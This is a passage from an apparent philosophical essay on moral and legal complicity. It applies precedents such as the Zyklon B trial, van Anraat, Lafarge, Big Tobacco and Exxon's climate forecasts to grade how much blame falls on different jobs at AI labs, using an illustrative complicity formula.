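Weinbacher's lawyer complained that the prosecutors had taken no action against the bookkeeper Sehm or a stenographer who had read one of Tesch's reports, although both were said to have known about the gassing. He argued that Weinbacher should be acquitted because he too was only an employee. The comparison works better as an argument about control, because Weinbacher, unlike the other two, could cancel an order.

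After the verdict, Tesch's lawyer pleaded that the SS would have achieved its aims without him. The plea failed, and the Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone courts later rejected similar arguments that the perpetrators could have got the same help elsewhere.

### The IG Farben directors

An American tribunal at Nuremberg reached a different result in a 1948 case involving the same gas. The chemical company IG Farben owned part of Degesch, which supplied Zyklon B to the SS. Three senior IG Farben men, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hoerlein and Carl Wurster, sat on Degesch's board.

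The Nuernberg Military Tribunal had no doubt that the SS had used Degesch's gas for mass murder, but it acquitted the three directors of this charge. It found they had no persuasive influence over how Degesch was run and no significant knowledge of what customers did with the gas. The board seldom met, and the reports it received were "not very enlightening". A manager, Dr Peters, made most of the operating decisions.

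Peters did know about the extermination programme. He testified that an SS man named Gerstein told him in the summer of 1943, after swearing him to secrecy on pain of death, and that he carefully kept the secret. The judges also refused to infer knowledge from the size of the shipments. Crowded camps with poor sanitation needed a lot of insecticide, so a director could see large orders without realising that the SS was killing people.

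Prosecutors in Hamburg had used the same kind of inference against Weinbacher. His court may simply have been harsher, but his role also differed from that of the directors, who looked after an investment. He handled the firm's orders and letters whenever Tesch was away.

Troublingly, the tribunal's approach gives more protection to a board that meets rarely and reads little. A director who arranged to stay uninformed would have a much weaker excuse, at least morally, than one whose manager hid the truth from him. The boards of AI labs would find it harder to plead ignorance. Anthropic's board, for example, must approve some of the company's risk reports, so its members should see the evidence and can refuse approval.

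### Frans van Anraat

Frans van Anraat was a Dutch trader who sold Iraq thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. He supplied more than 1,100 tonnes between April 1984 and August 1988, and after 1984 he was the Iraqi government's only supplier, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Dutch Businessman Properly Convicted as Accomplice in Iraqi Mustard Gas Attack*. Iraq used the gas against Iranians and against its own Kurdish population.

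In December 2005, a court in The Hague convicted Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who had sold chemicals to Iraq, of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The presiding judge said van Anraat could not defend himself by arguing that Iraq's chemical attacks would have happened without him (Dawn, *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*). In May 2007, an appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years and called him "driven by naked greed" (Opinio Juris, *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide*, 2007). The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2009 but cut six months from the sentence because the case had lasted so long.

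The appeal court reasoned that van Anraat knew Iraq would probably use mustard gas again, because he knew that his chemical went into the gas, that Iraq was at war and that it had used the gas before. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) adds that he remained Iraq's sole supplier even after the 1988 attack on Halabja, which killed 5,000 people. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the court also held that an accomplice's help need not be indispensable, as long as it promoted the crime or made it easier.

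Both courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. The trial court found no proof that he knew the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurdish population. The appeal judges considered a lower standard from Dutch law, under which an accomplice need only knowingly accept a reasonable chance of the outcome, and found that the evidence didn't meet even that. Supplying the same chemical therefore made him an accomplice to one crime but not to another, because he knew about the gas attacks but apparently not about the plan behind them. The degree of complicity of someone at an AI lab likewise depends on which wrong is being assessed.

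### When an ordinary sale becomes complicity

*Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) discusses "neutral business assistance", lawyers' term for help that a company gives through ordinary and apparently lawful trade. The seller wants a profit and doesn't set out to help with a crime, but the sale makes the crime easier.

Lawyers disagree about when such a sale is criminal. The German scholar Thomas Weigend thinks an arms dealer who sells to a dictator at the normal price and on normal terms isn't an accomplice to crimes against humanity, even if he knows they will follow. Weigend considers the dealer liable if he charges extra because of an embargo or sells weapons designed for killing civilians, because he has then adapted the deal to the crime. German courts ask instead whether the seller acted in "solidarity" with the criminal,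 which can include knowing that the customer will use the goods to commit a crime.

To convict someone of helping with a crime, international tribunals have mostly required only that he knew he was helping, and they don't excuse him because the help was part of his routine duties. The International Criminal Court's founding statute requires more for a conviction in one respect, because it refers to helping "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Lawyers still argue over whether this means the helper must want the crime to happen or only want to give the help.

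Suppose an AI company sells its standard chatbot at list price to a police force, and the account manager knows the force is hunting dissidents. On Weigend's view, she isn't an accomplice. A court that required only knowledge might convict her if the chatbot helped the police find people. An engineer who then adapts the model to pick out dissidents' messages isn't protected by Weigend's rule, because he has tailored the product to the wrongdoing.

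The help must also have a substantial effect on the crime. Hajdin argues that in practice even seemingly trivial help usually meets this threshold. The legal scholar James Stewart warns that without some threshold, a serial murderer's grandmother might count as an accomplice.

Some courts look at what the company sold. In a 2009 case about apartheid in South Africa, a US federal court contrasted poison gas with money and building materials, which a buyer can put to many uses. On this view, goods designed to kill are more closely connected to a killing than a loan is. Hajdin thinks the distinction is arbitrary, because money or computers can cause at least as much harm as weapons. He wants courts to weigh the harm caused by a company's help against its social benefits.

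His proposal has some appeal for general-purpose AI, but only the good that the police would do with the chatbot should count in favor of selling it to them. Refusing the police force's order wouldn't stop hospitals and schools from using the same chatbot, so the benefits to them can't justify that sale.

A customer's purpose may also be obvious before delivery or emerge only later. Zyklon B was an ordinary pesticide when Tesch's firm began selling it to the camps, and if the prosecution was right, further sales became criminal once Tesch learned what the SS was doing. An AI company that keeps serving a customer after learning of serious misuse can't rely on the original contract having been innocent.

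### Corporate judgments in 2026

On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted the French cement company Lafarge of financing terrorism. The company had paid about €5.6 million to Islamic State and two other armed groups in 2013 and 2014 to keep a Syrian factory open. It was convicted for making the payments, not for complicity in the groups' attacks. A separate investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity is still open.

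The court described what each person had done. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, approved the principle of dealing with the groups and received six years in prison. His former deputy, Christian Herrault, who led the negotiations with Islamic State, received five years. Of two former managers of the Syrian subsidiary, one received five years and the other three years, two of them suspended. Intermediaries and plant security officers received between 18 months and seven years.

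At least one person without a senior post therefore received a longer sentence than the chief executive. None of the intermediaries or security officers attended the hearing, which may have affected their sentences, but the sentences clearly didn't follow rank. Someone who deals directly with an armed group may contribute more to financing it than a manager above him.

The defendants said that the armed groups had extorted the money and that keeping the factory open had protected its employees. The court found that Lafarge had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the plant. Syrian employees testified about snipers, kidnappings and threats of dismissal if they didn't come to work. Lawyers for Lafont and Herrault said they would appeal. An AI lab's claim that it must keep building to protect the public should likewise be checked against how it treats the public.

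In the United States, members of the Falun Gong religious movement sued Cisco Systems, alleging that it had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government identify and persecute them. On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the Court held that courts can't create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, a law on which such claims often rely. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, under which one plaintiff had sued two Cisco executives, doesn't cover aiding and abetting. The Court decided only whether the plaintiffs could sue under these laws, so it didn't rule on whether anyone at Cisco was complicit.

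In Sweden, two former oil executives, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, have stood trial for complicity in war crimes in Sudan. Prosecutors allege that the two men asked Sudan's government to put its army in charge of security at an exploration site, and that this led to bombings and killings. Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026) reports that prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. The court expected to rule in late December 2026.

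### How far the comparison fits an AI lab

In all the convictions the buyers or recipients were already committing crimes, and the question was whether the accused knew. The alleged wrong at a lab is usually a risk, and nobody can be as sure that a future model will cause a catastrophe as van Anraat was that Iraq would use mustard gas. The Dutch standard of accepting a reasonable chance fits labs better, because it doesn't require certainty. But van Anraat's judges applied it to assistance with another person's deliberate crime, and an accidental catastrophe may involve no such crime. The standard is therefore a safer guide to moral judgements than to what courts would do.

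Another difference is that Tesch's firm was an accomplice to the SS, whereas a lab that trains a model recklessly commits the wrong itself. Its staff are therefore one step closer to the wrong than a supplier's employees. The comparison fits better when a customer misuses a model, because the customer is then the principal and the lab is the supplier.

How much a person knows about misuse depends on how much of the business they can see. Suppose a lab has 5,000 business customers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the model for a serious crime. An account manager who handles one of them can reasonably trust his customer. An executive responsible for all 5,000 should expect at least one crime, since the chance of avoiding them all is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%. Even without knowing which customer will do it, she has enough reason to pay for checks on all of them.

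Control over supply separates lab jobs more clearly. OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone else to make the final decision on a release, and the designee would have a power much like Weinbacher's in Tesch's absence. The designee couldn't use the fact that the chief executive runs the company as an excuse. A sales manager who can turn down a dangerous customer also has control, but only over supply to that customer.

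Most cluster engineers are more like Drosihn, because they have technical skill but no say in who gets the model. But Drosihn's inspections were not part of supplying the gas, and the deliveries to Auschwitz could have continued if he had resigned. An engineer who keeps a training run going helps to make the product, and if few people can do her job, she can delay the product by refusing to work. She may therefore have some power to influence the supply, which was the judge advocate's test.

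An evaluator often has more influence than Drosihn did. She can't veto a release, but executives ask for her report before they decide. Drosihn's acquittal would give her little protection if she knew a model was dangerous and left that out of her report.

His acquittal also doesn't show that he was blameless, because the Hamburg court decided only whether he was guilty of supplying the gas. If his own account was true, he saw abuses in the camps, told his employer and went on working for him. The prosecutor made a similar distinction in another British trial of the period, the Essen lynching case. A German officer named Heyer had told an escort not to protect prisoners of war from a mob. The prosecutor accepted that this order alone was not "sufficiently proximate" to the killing to convict him of it, and the court convicted him because of what he had said in favour of the killing. A note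 on the case, printed beside *The Zyklon B Case* in the official reports, adds that giving such an order could still be a different war crime, since soldiers have a duty to protect their prisoners.

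## Tobacco and oil companies: scientists, marketers, lawyers and lobbyists

Tobacco and oil companies learned about the harm their products caused partly by paying scientists to study it, whereas the men who sold poison gas learned about its use from their customers. Lawsuits and journalists have since made many of the companies' internal documents public, so we can compare what people in particular jobs knew with what the companies told everyone else.

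### The ruling against the cigarette makers

In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette manufacturers and two industry bodies under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury and found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that they had defrauded smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. The companies had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny that smoking causes disease, although they acknowledged the link in their own documents.

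According to the passage quoted by Blackstone Today (2009), Kessler also found that various defendants had suppressed, concealed and ended scientific research and destroyed documents, partly because they feared lawsuits and regulation. The penalties were light. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that she said an earlier appeals court ruling had prevented her from imposing heavier ones.

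### Victor DeNoble's rats

Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, ran a small laboratory at Philip Morris from 1980 to 1984. According to the *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he took the job because he thought the work could make cigarettes safer. The company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would be just as rewarding to the brain but less harmful to the heart. His team tested several hundred candidates and found one that looked promising.

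The team also found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, and used blocking drugs to test whether the effect came from the brain. Philip Morris allowed DeNoble to submit the results to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted the paper. In July 1983, two months before publication, his managers told him to withdraw it.

He had presented his work at the company's New York headquarters the year before. A senior executive, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should risk a billion-dollar industry "on rats pressing a lever to get nicotine". In early 1983 lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents.

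This is mainly DeNoble's own account. Steven Parrish, a senior vice-president of Philip Morris, said DeNoble had made his findings more dramatic over time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Say Nicotine Research Was Suppressed* (1994). But a March 1983 company memo supports DeNoble on the secrecy. According to the memo, Philip Morris had restricted much of the documentation to directors and vice-presidents because his work was sensitive.

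### How honest research became part of the deception

One of DeNoble's results suited the company. Rats that had regularly received nicotine behaved normally when the doses stopped, which suggested that nicotine doesn't cause physical dependence. His manager wrote in a memo that this was DeNoble's most important finding for Philip Morris and the industry. DeNoble says it was the only study the company encouraged him to publish.

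As an example with invented percentages, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that nicotine is addictive. A study like this has a 40% chance of finding no withdrawal effects if nicotine is addictive and an 80% chance if it isn't. After reading the study, she should lower her estimate to 33%. Suppose also that the lever experiment had a 90% chance of getting its result if nicotine is addictive and a 30% chance if it isn't. If she reads both studies, her estimate should be 60%. A company can therefore mislead people by publishing one true result and withholding another.

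An AI evaluator could help to deceive the public if a lab published her four reassuring tests and withheld an unfavourable fifth, just as an economist could if her managers released only her favourable reports. She can try to prevent this by asking the lab, before she starts, to publish a list of every test it runs, even if some details have to remain secret. Readers would then at least know that a result was missing.

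DeNoble's research could also have made cigarettes more addictive. His team found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, affected rats more strongly together than their separate effects would predict. Executives wanted to know which ratio of the two was most rewarding, and discussed using it in a product they would sell first in South America. DeNoble studied the ratios and sketched a filter that would let the company adjust both chemicals.

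He knew of no commercial cigarette that used this work, but the work makes him a less clear example of a scientist who only measured a hazard. If Philip Morris had built a more addictive cigarette from his sketch, he would have helped plan it, even though he had joined the company to make smoking safer.

### Lawyers, marketers and trade bodies

Kessler was especially critical of the lawyers, who she said had played "an absolutely central role" in the fraud (CNNMoney, 2006). Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her finding that they devised national and international strategy and told scientists what research to do and what to avoid.

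Advising a client about a lawsuit is ordinary legal work, but a lawyer who decides which experiments may go ahead is a plan-maker, and may be more responsible for the public's ignorance than the scientists who obey. Lawyers are not among the four groups of AI lab staff compared here, but a lab lawyer who blocked an evaluator's report to avoid a lawsuit could be more complicit than anyone on the evaluation team.

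Marketers deceived customers more directly. Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" and to run corrective advertisements, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. Philip Morris's psychologists had studied "compensation", in which people who switch to weaker cigarettes inhale more deeply or smoke more of them. A marketer who knew about this and still presented "light" cigarettes as safer was lying, but a colleague who designed the packet might never have seen the research.

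Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for marketers who advertise to teenagers, because they know whom they are trying to reach even if they don't understand the chemistry of smoke. A California appeals court, citing Kessler's decision, said the companies had a history of targeting young people "while professing ignorance of wrongdoing".

The industry also used science as public relations. In 1954 the chief executives of the biggest US tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that funding science and using it to create doubt was better than shunning it. A scientist who did sound work with a grant from the council could still make the council look more respectable.

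A second body, the Tobacco Institute, issued press releases and advertisements for the whole industry. A spokesman who repeated the Institute's denials was a plan-taker if others had written them, but he also told the lies himself, so his lack of influence over the plan is little excuse. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes how a 1998 settlement dissolved both bodies. Kessler then barred the US companies from recreating them.

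### Jeffrey Wigand and the personal cost

The government sued only organisations. During the case, Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. Seven tobacco chief executives had told Congress under oath in 1994 that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Prosecutors investigated them for possible perjury but never charged them.

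A scientist who spoke out could face worse consequences than any of these executives faced for concealment. Jeffrey Wigand was vice-president for research and development at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, until it dismissed him in 1993. In a CBS interview broadcast in February 1996, he said the company had used ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine. He also said it had kept a flavouring in its pipe tobacco after he warned that the flavouring might cause cancer. Brown & Williamson sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and dropped the case only in 1997, as part of a wider settlement.

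Wigand was more senior than DeNoble, so he had more power to object and more responsibility for what his department did. By his own account, he objected while he worked there. Going public made the deception harder to continue, though it couldn't undo his four years of work for the company.

DeNoble waited longer. When government investigators contacted him in 1994, ten years after he left Philip Morris, he told them he was bound by a secrecy agreement. He testified to Congress that April. The threat of a lawsuit reduces his responsibility for staying silent, though by less than a threat of violence would.

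DeNoble's silence could have done a lot of harm even if his rat study would have changed few minds. The US Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988, about five years after he withdrew his paper. Smoking was killing roughly 400,000 Americans a year. If publishing on time had prevented one in a thousand of the deaths over those five years, it would have saved about 2,000 lives.

### Exxon's forecasts

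Exxon's scientists began warning executives about global warming in the 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of the company's forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 with their own models, mostly in collaboration with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

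Supran and his colleagues compared the rate of warming in each projection with the rate that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63%. If different scenarios from the same graph or table count as one projection, ten out of 12 passed, or 83%. In a second comparison, which allowed for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases, 75% passed by either count.

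They also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no warming)

A forecast scores 75% if it is typically off by 0.1°C where a forecast of no warming would be off by 0.4°C. Projections from Exxon's own models averaged 72% on the first comparison and 75% on the second. Academic and government models averaged 69% on both.

A vague forecast can pass the first test more easily, because wider error bars leave more room for agreement. The skill score partly protects against this, since wide error bars alone can't earn a high score. Two of the three researchers had also advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported oil divestment campaigns, but other people can check their results against the public documents.

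Exxon's public statements were very different. A 1988 memo described a strategy of emphasising uncertainty about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that climate science was too uncertain for "reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to show what 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would do compared with 450, although an Exxon forecast from 1982 had implied that the difference would be an extra 1.3°C of warming.

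Tillerson may never have seen that forecast, but a chief executive should ask his own scientists about their predictions before telling the public what science can't predict.

Lobbyists took the same message to Washington. In 2021 Greenpeace UK published a secret recording of Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, saying that the company had aggressively fought some of the climate science. ExxonMobil's chief executive said McCoy's comments did not represent the company's views. If McCoy was right, the people who fought the science had a more direct role in the deception than the scientists whose work it contradicted.

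Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over climate change. In May 2025 Misti Leon, whose mother died in the Seattle heatwave of 2021, sued several oil companies, but no individual employees, for wrongful death. ExxonMobil won a case in 2019, when a New York court rejected the state's claim that the company had misled investors about the costs of climate regulation.

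Oil staff might also contribute to emissions, which is a different wrong from deceiving people about them. If an oil company lies about the climate, a driller contributes much less to the lie than a publicist who denies the danger, even if the driller's work produces far more carbon dioxide.

### Measuring a hazard and concealing it

Exxon's projections appeared in seven internal memos and five scientific papers, so anyone who read the right journals could find some of its research. Philip Morris withheld DeNoble's result, while Exxon let its scientists publish and then contradicted them. The Exxon scientists had a better defence than DeNoble because they had published their findings where other people could check them.

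Blame for concealing DeNoble's result belongs mainly to whoever ordered him to withdraw his paper, because that order kept smokers from learning something they otherwise would have. DeNoble deserves a smaller share because he complied. Although the company couldn't have hidden the result without his experiment, the experiment itself didn't make smokers worse off, since they would have known no more if he had never run it.

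This defence of private research is incomplete because DeNoble could have published the same experiment in 1983 if he had done it at a university. An evaluator who accepts permanent secrecy may likewise be giving up work that would have informed the public, unless nobody outside the lab could do the tests. She still has a good reason to accept secrecy if executives act on what she finds.

Reports that executives ignore may still matter later. Exxon's memos helped researchers and prosecutors show what the company had known. A written warning also makes it harder for an executive to plead ignorance, so an evaluator should put serious findings in writing even when she expects him to ignore them. But lawsuits can take decades, and a judgment may come too late to be much help to the people a model has harmed.

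Some scientists helped with the concealment. Kluger recounts in *The writings of Richard Kluger* that Helmut Wakeham, who led research at Philip Morris, told a reporter early in his career there that he was "simply applying scientific facts and methodology to tobacco problems". In 1961 Wakeham gave colleagues a presentation on the cancer-causing substances in cigarette smoke. But in a 1976 television interview he played down the danger of smoking by saying that apple sauce is harmful too if people eat too much of it. He had the same scientific training and knowledge of the risk in both settings, but he became more complicit when he used his authority as a scientist to reassure the public.

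### How well the comparison fits AI labs

By 1964 scientists agreed that smoking causes disease, whereas they still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI researcher who dismisses that danger may be sincere, and if so she is less to blame than a tobacco executive who denied the link between smoking and cancer in 1970. But expert disagreement doesn't excuse hiding evidence. Kessler found that the tobacco companies' deception began before there was a scientific consensus. A new result can also change more minds while experts are divided, so an evaluator with strong evidence about a danger has a greater duty to share it when the danger is disputed.

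Cigarettes gave smokers pleasure but had few other benefits. Oil has heated homes and moved food and medicine around the world, and AI may also do a great deal of good. These benefits help justify the work of people who make the product, such as an oil driller or an engineer who keeps a training cluster running. They do much less to justify the work of people who conceal its dangers, because the public can't weigh its benefits against risks they don't know about. When a product has large benefits, honest people may also be tempted to hide bad news about it if they think the public would overreact.

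AI labs also publish warnings that their products could be dangerous, which the tobacco companies refused to do for decades. These warnings count in favour of lab staff if the alleged wrong is deception, but against them if it is recklessness, because they show that the company knew about the risk when it went ahead. The warnings also don't mean that the people exposed to the risk have consented to it.

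A general warning can also hide a specific result. A lab could say every year that AI might help terrorists without disclosing that its newest model gave such help in a test. Exxon's papers in scientific journals give reason to be similarly cautious about a lab's technical reports, because few people who hear a company's public statements will read its research.

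## Scoring the four kinds of job, and how far the ranking can be trusted

A scientist who published a warning and a publicist who contradicted it deserve very different grades, even though they worked for the same oil company. We can compare lab staff in the same way by setting the criteria side by side and putting rough numbers on them.

Complicity can only be graded against a specific wrong, so suppose there are two. In the first, a lab's executives release a model that can break into other people's computers, after tests they know were too weak to rule this out. In the second, the executives spend heavily to defeat a bill they privately believe would protect the public. Lepora and Goodin's formula doesn't apply to co-principals, but here the executives commit both wrongs and the staff below them are accomplices at most.

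### Eight posts compared

The table grades the staff for the first wrong, the reckless release. Each job appears twice, as a senior post and a junior one, and "high" always means more blame.

| Post | Centrality | Proximity | Irreversibility | Planning role | Knowledge | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining lead | High: every version uses his design | Low: several reviews follow | Middle: his methods outlast the model | Middle: chose the design, not the launch | High: knew how strong the model was | Middle: accepts some risk to build it |
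| On-call cluster engineer | Low: colleagues can cover her shifts | Low: reviews follow the run | Low: the lab can still keep the model private | Low: follows the run's schedule | Low: heard only general warnings | Low: wants the run to finish |
| Head of evaluations | High: a release needs her report | High: only final approval follows | Middle: a favourable report is awkward to withdraw | Middle: chose the tests | High: knew the tests were weak | Low: wants to find dangers |
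| Junior tester | Low: others run similar tests | Middle: her manager writes the report | Low: a repeat test can correct her | Low: runs tests that others wrote | Middle: saw only her own results | Low: wants to find dangers |
| Growth lead | Middle: her target makes a launch likelier | High: attends the launch meeting | Middle: customers expect the date | High: set the date | High: read the test summary | High: accepts the risk to launch on time |
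| Account manager | Low: one contract rarely matters | Middle: sells access at launch | Low: he can cancel a contract | Low: sells what exists | Low: saw only public claims | Middle: would rather sell than wait |
| Senior lobbyist | Low: the launch doesn't need her | Low: works on laws, not launches | Low: legislators can still act | Low: has no say in launches | Middle: read the company's warnings | Middle: thinks the company should go ahead |
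| Policy analyst | Low: the launch doesn't need him | Low: works for the lobbyist | Low: others can correct his figures | Low: works to instructions | Low: heard only general warnings | Low: has no view on the launch |

Timing is missing because all eight people act before the release. Responsiveness is missing too, since it varies more between individuals than between jobs.

### Turning the grades into numbers

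The scores below use invented numbers from 0 to 1. Both wrongs have a badness of 0.8, so only differences between the people can affect the ranking. The contribution figure combines the first four columns of the table and gives the most weight to centrality, so the growth lead's contribution is no larger than the pretraining lead's, although she is closer to the launch and did more of the planning.

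In each list, the figures are responsibility, contribution and shared purpose, in that order.

| Post | Release | Blame | Law | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining lead | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.4, 0.02, 0.1 | 0.05 |
| On-call cluster engineer | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.3, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Head of evaluations | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Junior tester | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.4, 0.02, 0.1 | 0.05 |
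| Growth lead | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5, 0.05, 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Account manager | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.3, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Senior lobbyist | 0.7, 0.05, 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Policy analyst | 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.27 |

For example, the pretraining lead's blame for the release is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.3), or 0.56. Staff outside the policy team contribute slightly to the defeat of the law, because the model's success helps pay for the campaign and lobbyists can quote the evaluators' reports.

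The pretraining lead is more than three times as blameworthy as the lobbyist for the release. But she is hardly to blame for the defeat of the law, for which the lobbyist has the highest score of the eight.

Seniority matters more than department for the release. The growth lead and the account manager both work on the commercial side, but their scores differ by 0.58, while the account manager's and the on-call engineer's differ by only 0.02. For the law, department matters more, since even the junior policy analyst scores higher than every senior person outside his team.

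### Which rankings survive

These scores depend on guesses about what people knew and wanted, so suppose that each person's responsibility and shared purpose could be up to 0.2 higher or lower, within the limits of 0 and 1. One person then ranks securely above another only if the first person's lowest possible score is higher than the second person's highest.

For the release, the growth lead stays above all four junior staff and the lobbyist, but only narrowly, since her lowest score is 0.42 and the junior tester's highest is 0.41. The growth lead, the pretraining lead and the head of evaluations could each come first.

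The lobbyist scores higher than the pretraining lead for the law and lower for the release, but only the first ranking is secure. For the law, her lowest score is 0.50 and his highest is 0.19. For the release, his lowest is 0.30 and her highest is 0.40, so a well-informed, enthusiastic lobbyist could outrank a reluctant pretraining lead who knew less. A change in one number alone would have to be large to reverse the release ranking. If only her score for shared purpose changed, it would have to rise from 0.2 to above 0.76.

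### Shared purpose counts for too much

Oddly, the lobbyist scores slightly higher than the on-call engineer for the release, at 0.168 against 0.156 before rounding, although the engineer contributed four times as much. About five sixths of the lobbyist's score comes from agreeing with a launch she had almost nothing to do with.

This happens because the formula in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* adds shared purpose without multiplying it by badness or contribution. The same flaw made a wallet thief's eager accomplice look worse than a reluctant contributor to genocide. Multiplying shared purpose by badness would fix that comparison, but it would leave the engineer and the lobbyist almost level, at 0.144 and 0.140.

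A larger change is to let shared purpose increase the blame for a contribution instead of adding blame of its own:

blame = responsibility × badness × contribution × (1 + shared purpose)

Lepora and Goodin did not propose this version of the formula. It gives the on-call engineer a score of 0.11 for the release and the lobbyist 0.03. Both halves of the reversal now pass the test, and all three senior staff outside the policy team still score higher than the other five people for the release. The head of evaluations also moves ahead of the pretraining lead, so the choice of formula affects the order at the top.

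Lepora and Goodin could object that approving of a wrong is bad in itself, however little someone helps. That seems right, but it is a reason to think worse of the lobbyist's attitude, not to call her more complicit in the release than someone who worked on the model.

### Combining the parts of a contribution

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) states that responsibility is zero if any of its parts is missing. It lists six parts of contribution but gives no rule for combining them.

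The rule for combining centrality and proximity can change the ranking. Suppose the pretraining lead has a centrality of 0.9 and a proximity of 0.1, while the junior tester has 0.3 and 0.5. If we average the two figures, the lead ranks higher, with 0.5 to the tester's 0.4. If we multiply them, the tester ranks higher, with 0.15 to the lead's 0.09.

Neither multiplying nor averaging works for every part of the score. Multiplying would assign no blame to someone who smuggled a rifle to an assassin exactly as instructed, because her planning role was zero. Averaging would assign some blame to a person who stood beside the assassin and could not have affected the killing. A sensible rule would probably multiply by centrality, so that an act that could make no difference scores zero, and count a planning role as making a contribution worse.

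Lepora and Goodin acknowledge that several of the parts "may well interact". For example, the discount for acting early should be smaller for an act that is hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

A planning role can count twice. Lepora and Goodin describe it as part of a person's mental stance, but the formula includes it in contribution. If the growth lead set an early launch date because she was willing to take the risk, her willingness raises her shared-purpose score and the date raises her contribution score.

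### Small contributions and special duties

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, raises a problem with multiplying the badness of a wrong by a person's contribution to it. The contribution acts as a "discount factor", so someone who contributes only slightly to a terrible wrong gets almost no blame.

Katz imagines Carla, who is thinking of buying a dress from a huge retailer when she learns that enslaved children made it. A million other customers buy the dresses each year, and the retailer would reconsider only if sales fell below about 10,000. Buying the dress would still be a contribution, but such a small one that even a modest saving might seem to outweigh it.

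Katz accepts that small contributions matter less, because otherwise it might be seriously wrong to light a gas oven, which creates a tiny risk of killing somebody. But Katz thinks Carla has other reasons not to buy the dress, since doing so conflicts with her values and shows less concern for the children than they deserve. Katz regards this disrespect as a kind of offence rather than a clear moral wrong.

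An account manager who learns that a release was reckless may be in a similar position. If he keeps selling the model because he thinks his share of the harm is negligible, he may be right, but he also shows how little he cares about the people whose computers are at risk. His score of 0.14 measures this poorly, because shared purpose means wanting what the executives want, and he may not care.

The formula leaves out special duties. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a swimmer drowning off a crowded beach. Every competent swimmer who does nothing may be to blame, but the lifeguard on duty is more to blame. A lab hires evaluators to look for danger and report it, so an evaluator who says nothing about a dangerous result deserves more blame than a recruiter who heard about it and also said nothing, even if either could have stopped the release.

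A score also leaves out any blame for what colleagues did. On Collins and de Haan's account, that blame would probably extend further for the growth lead than for the analyst.

### What the decimals hide

The head of evaluations scores 0.52 because her contribution is set at 0.6, which assumes that her weak report helped the executives release the model. Someone who thinks they would have released it anyway, and that her report led to some useful safeguards, might put her contribution at 0.1, which would lower her score to 0.16 and move her from third place to fifth. Whether evaluation enables releases or restrains them is one of the hardest questions about these jobs, and the formula requires the scorer to answer it with a single number.

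Some philosophers would also object to making blame depend so heavily on contribution. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people are to blame for a collective harm insofar as they knowingly take part in it, whether or not they causally contribute to it. If we ranked the staff by knowledge alone, the head of evaluations would come first for the release. Lepora and Goodin reply to views of this type that contributing and taking part are different. They point out that someone who gives money to a Scout troop helps its project without joining the troop. An account manager who sells a model might likewise say that he never took part in deciding to release it.

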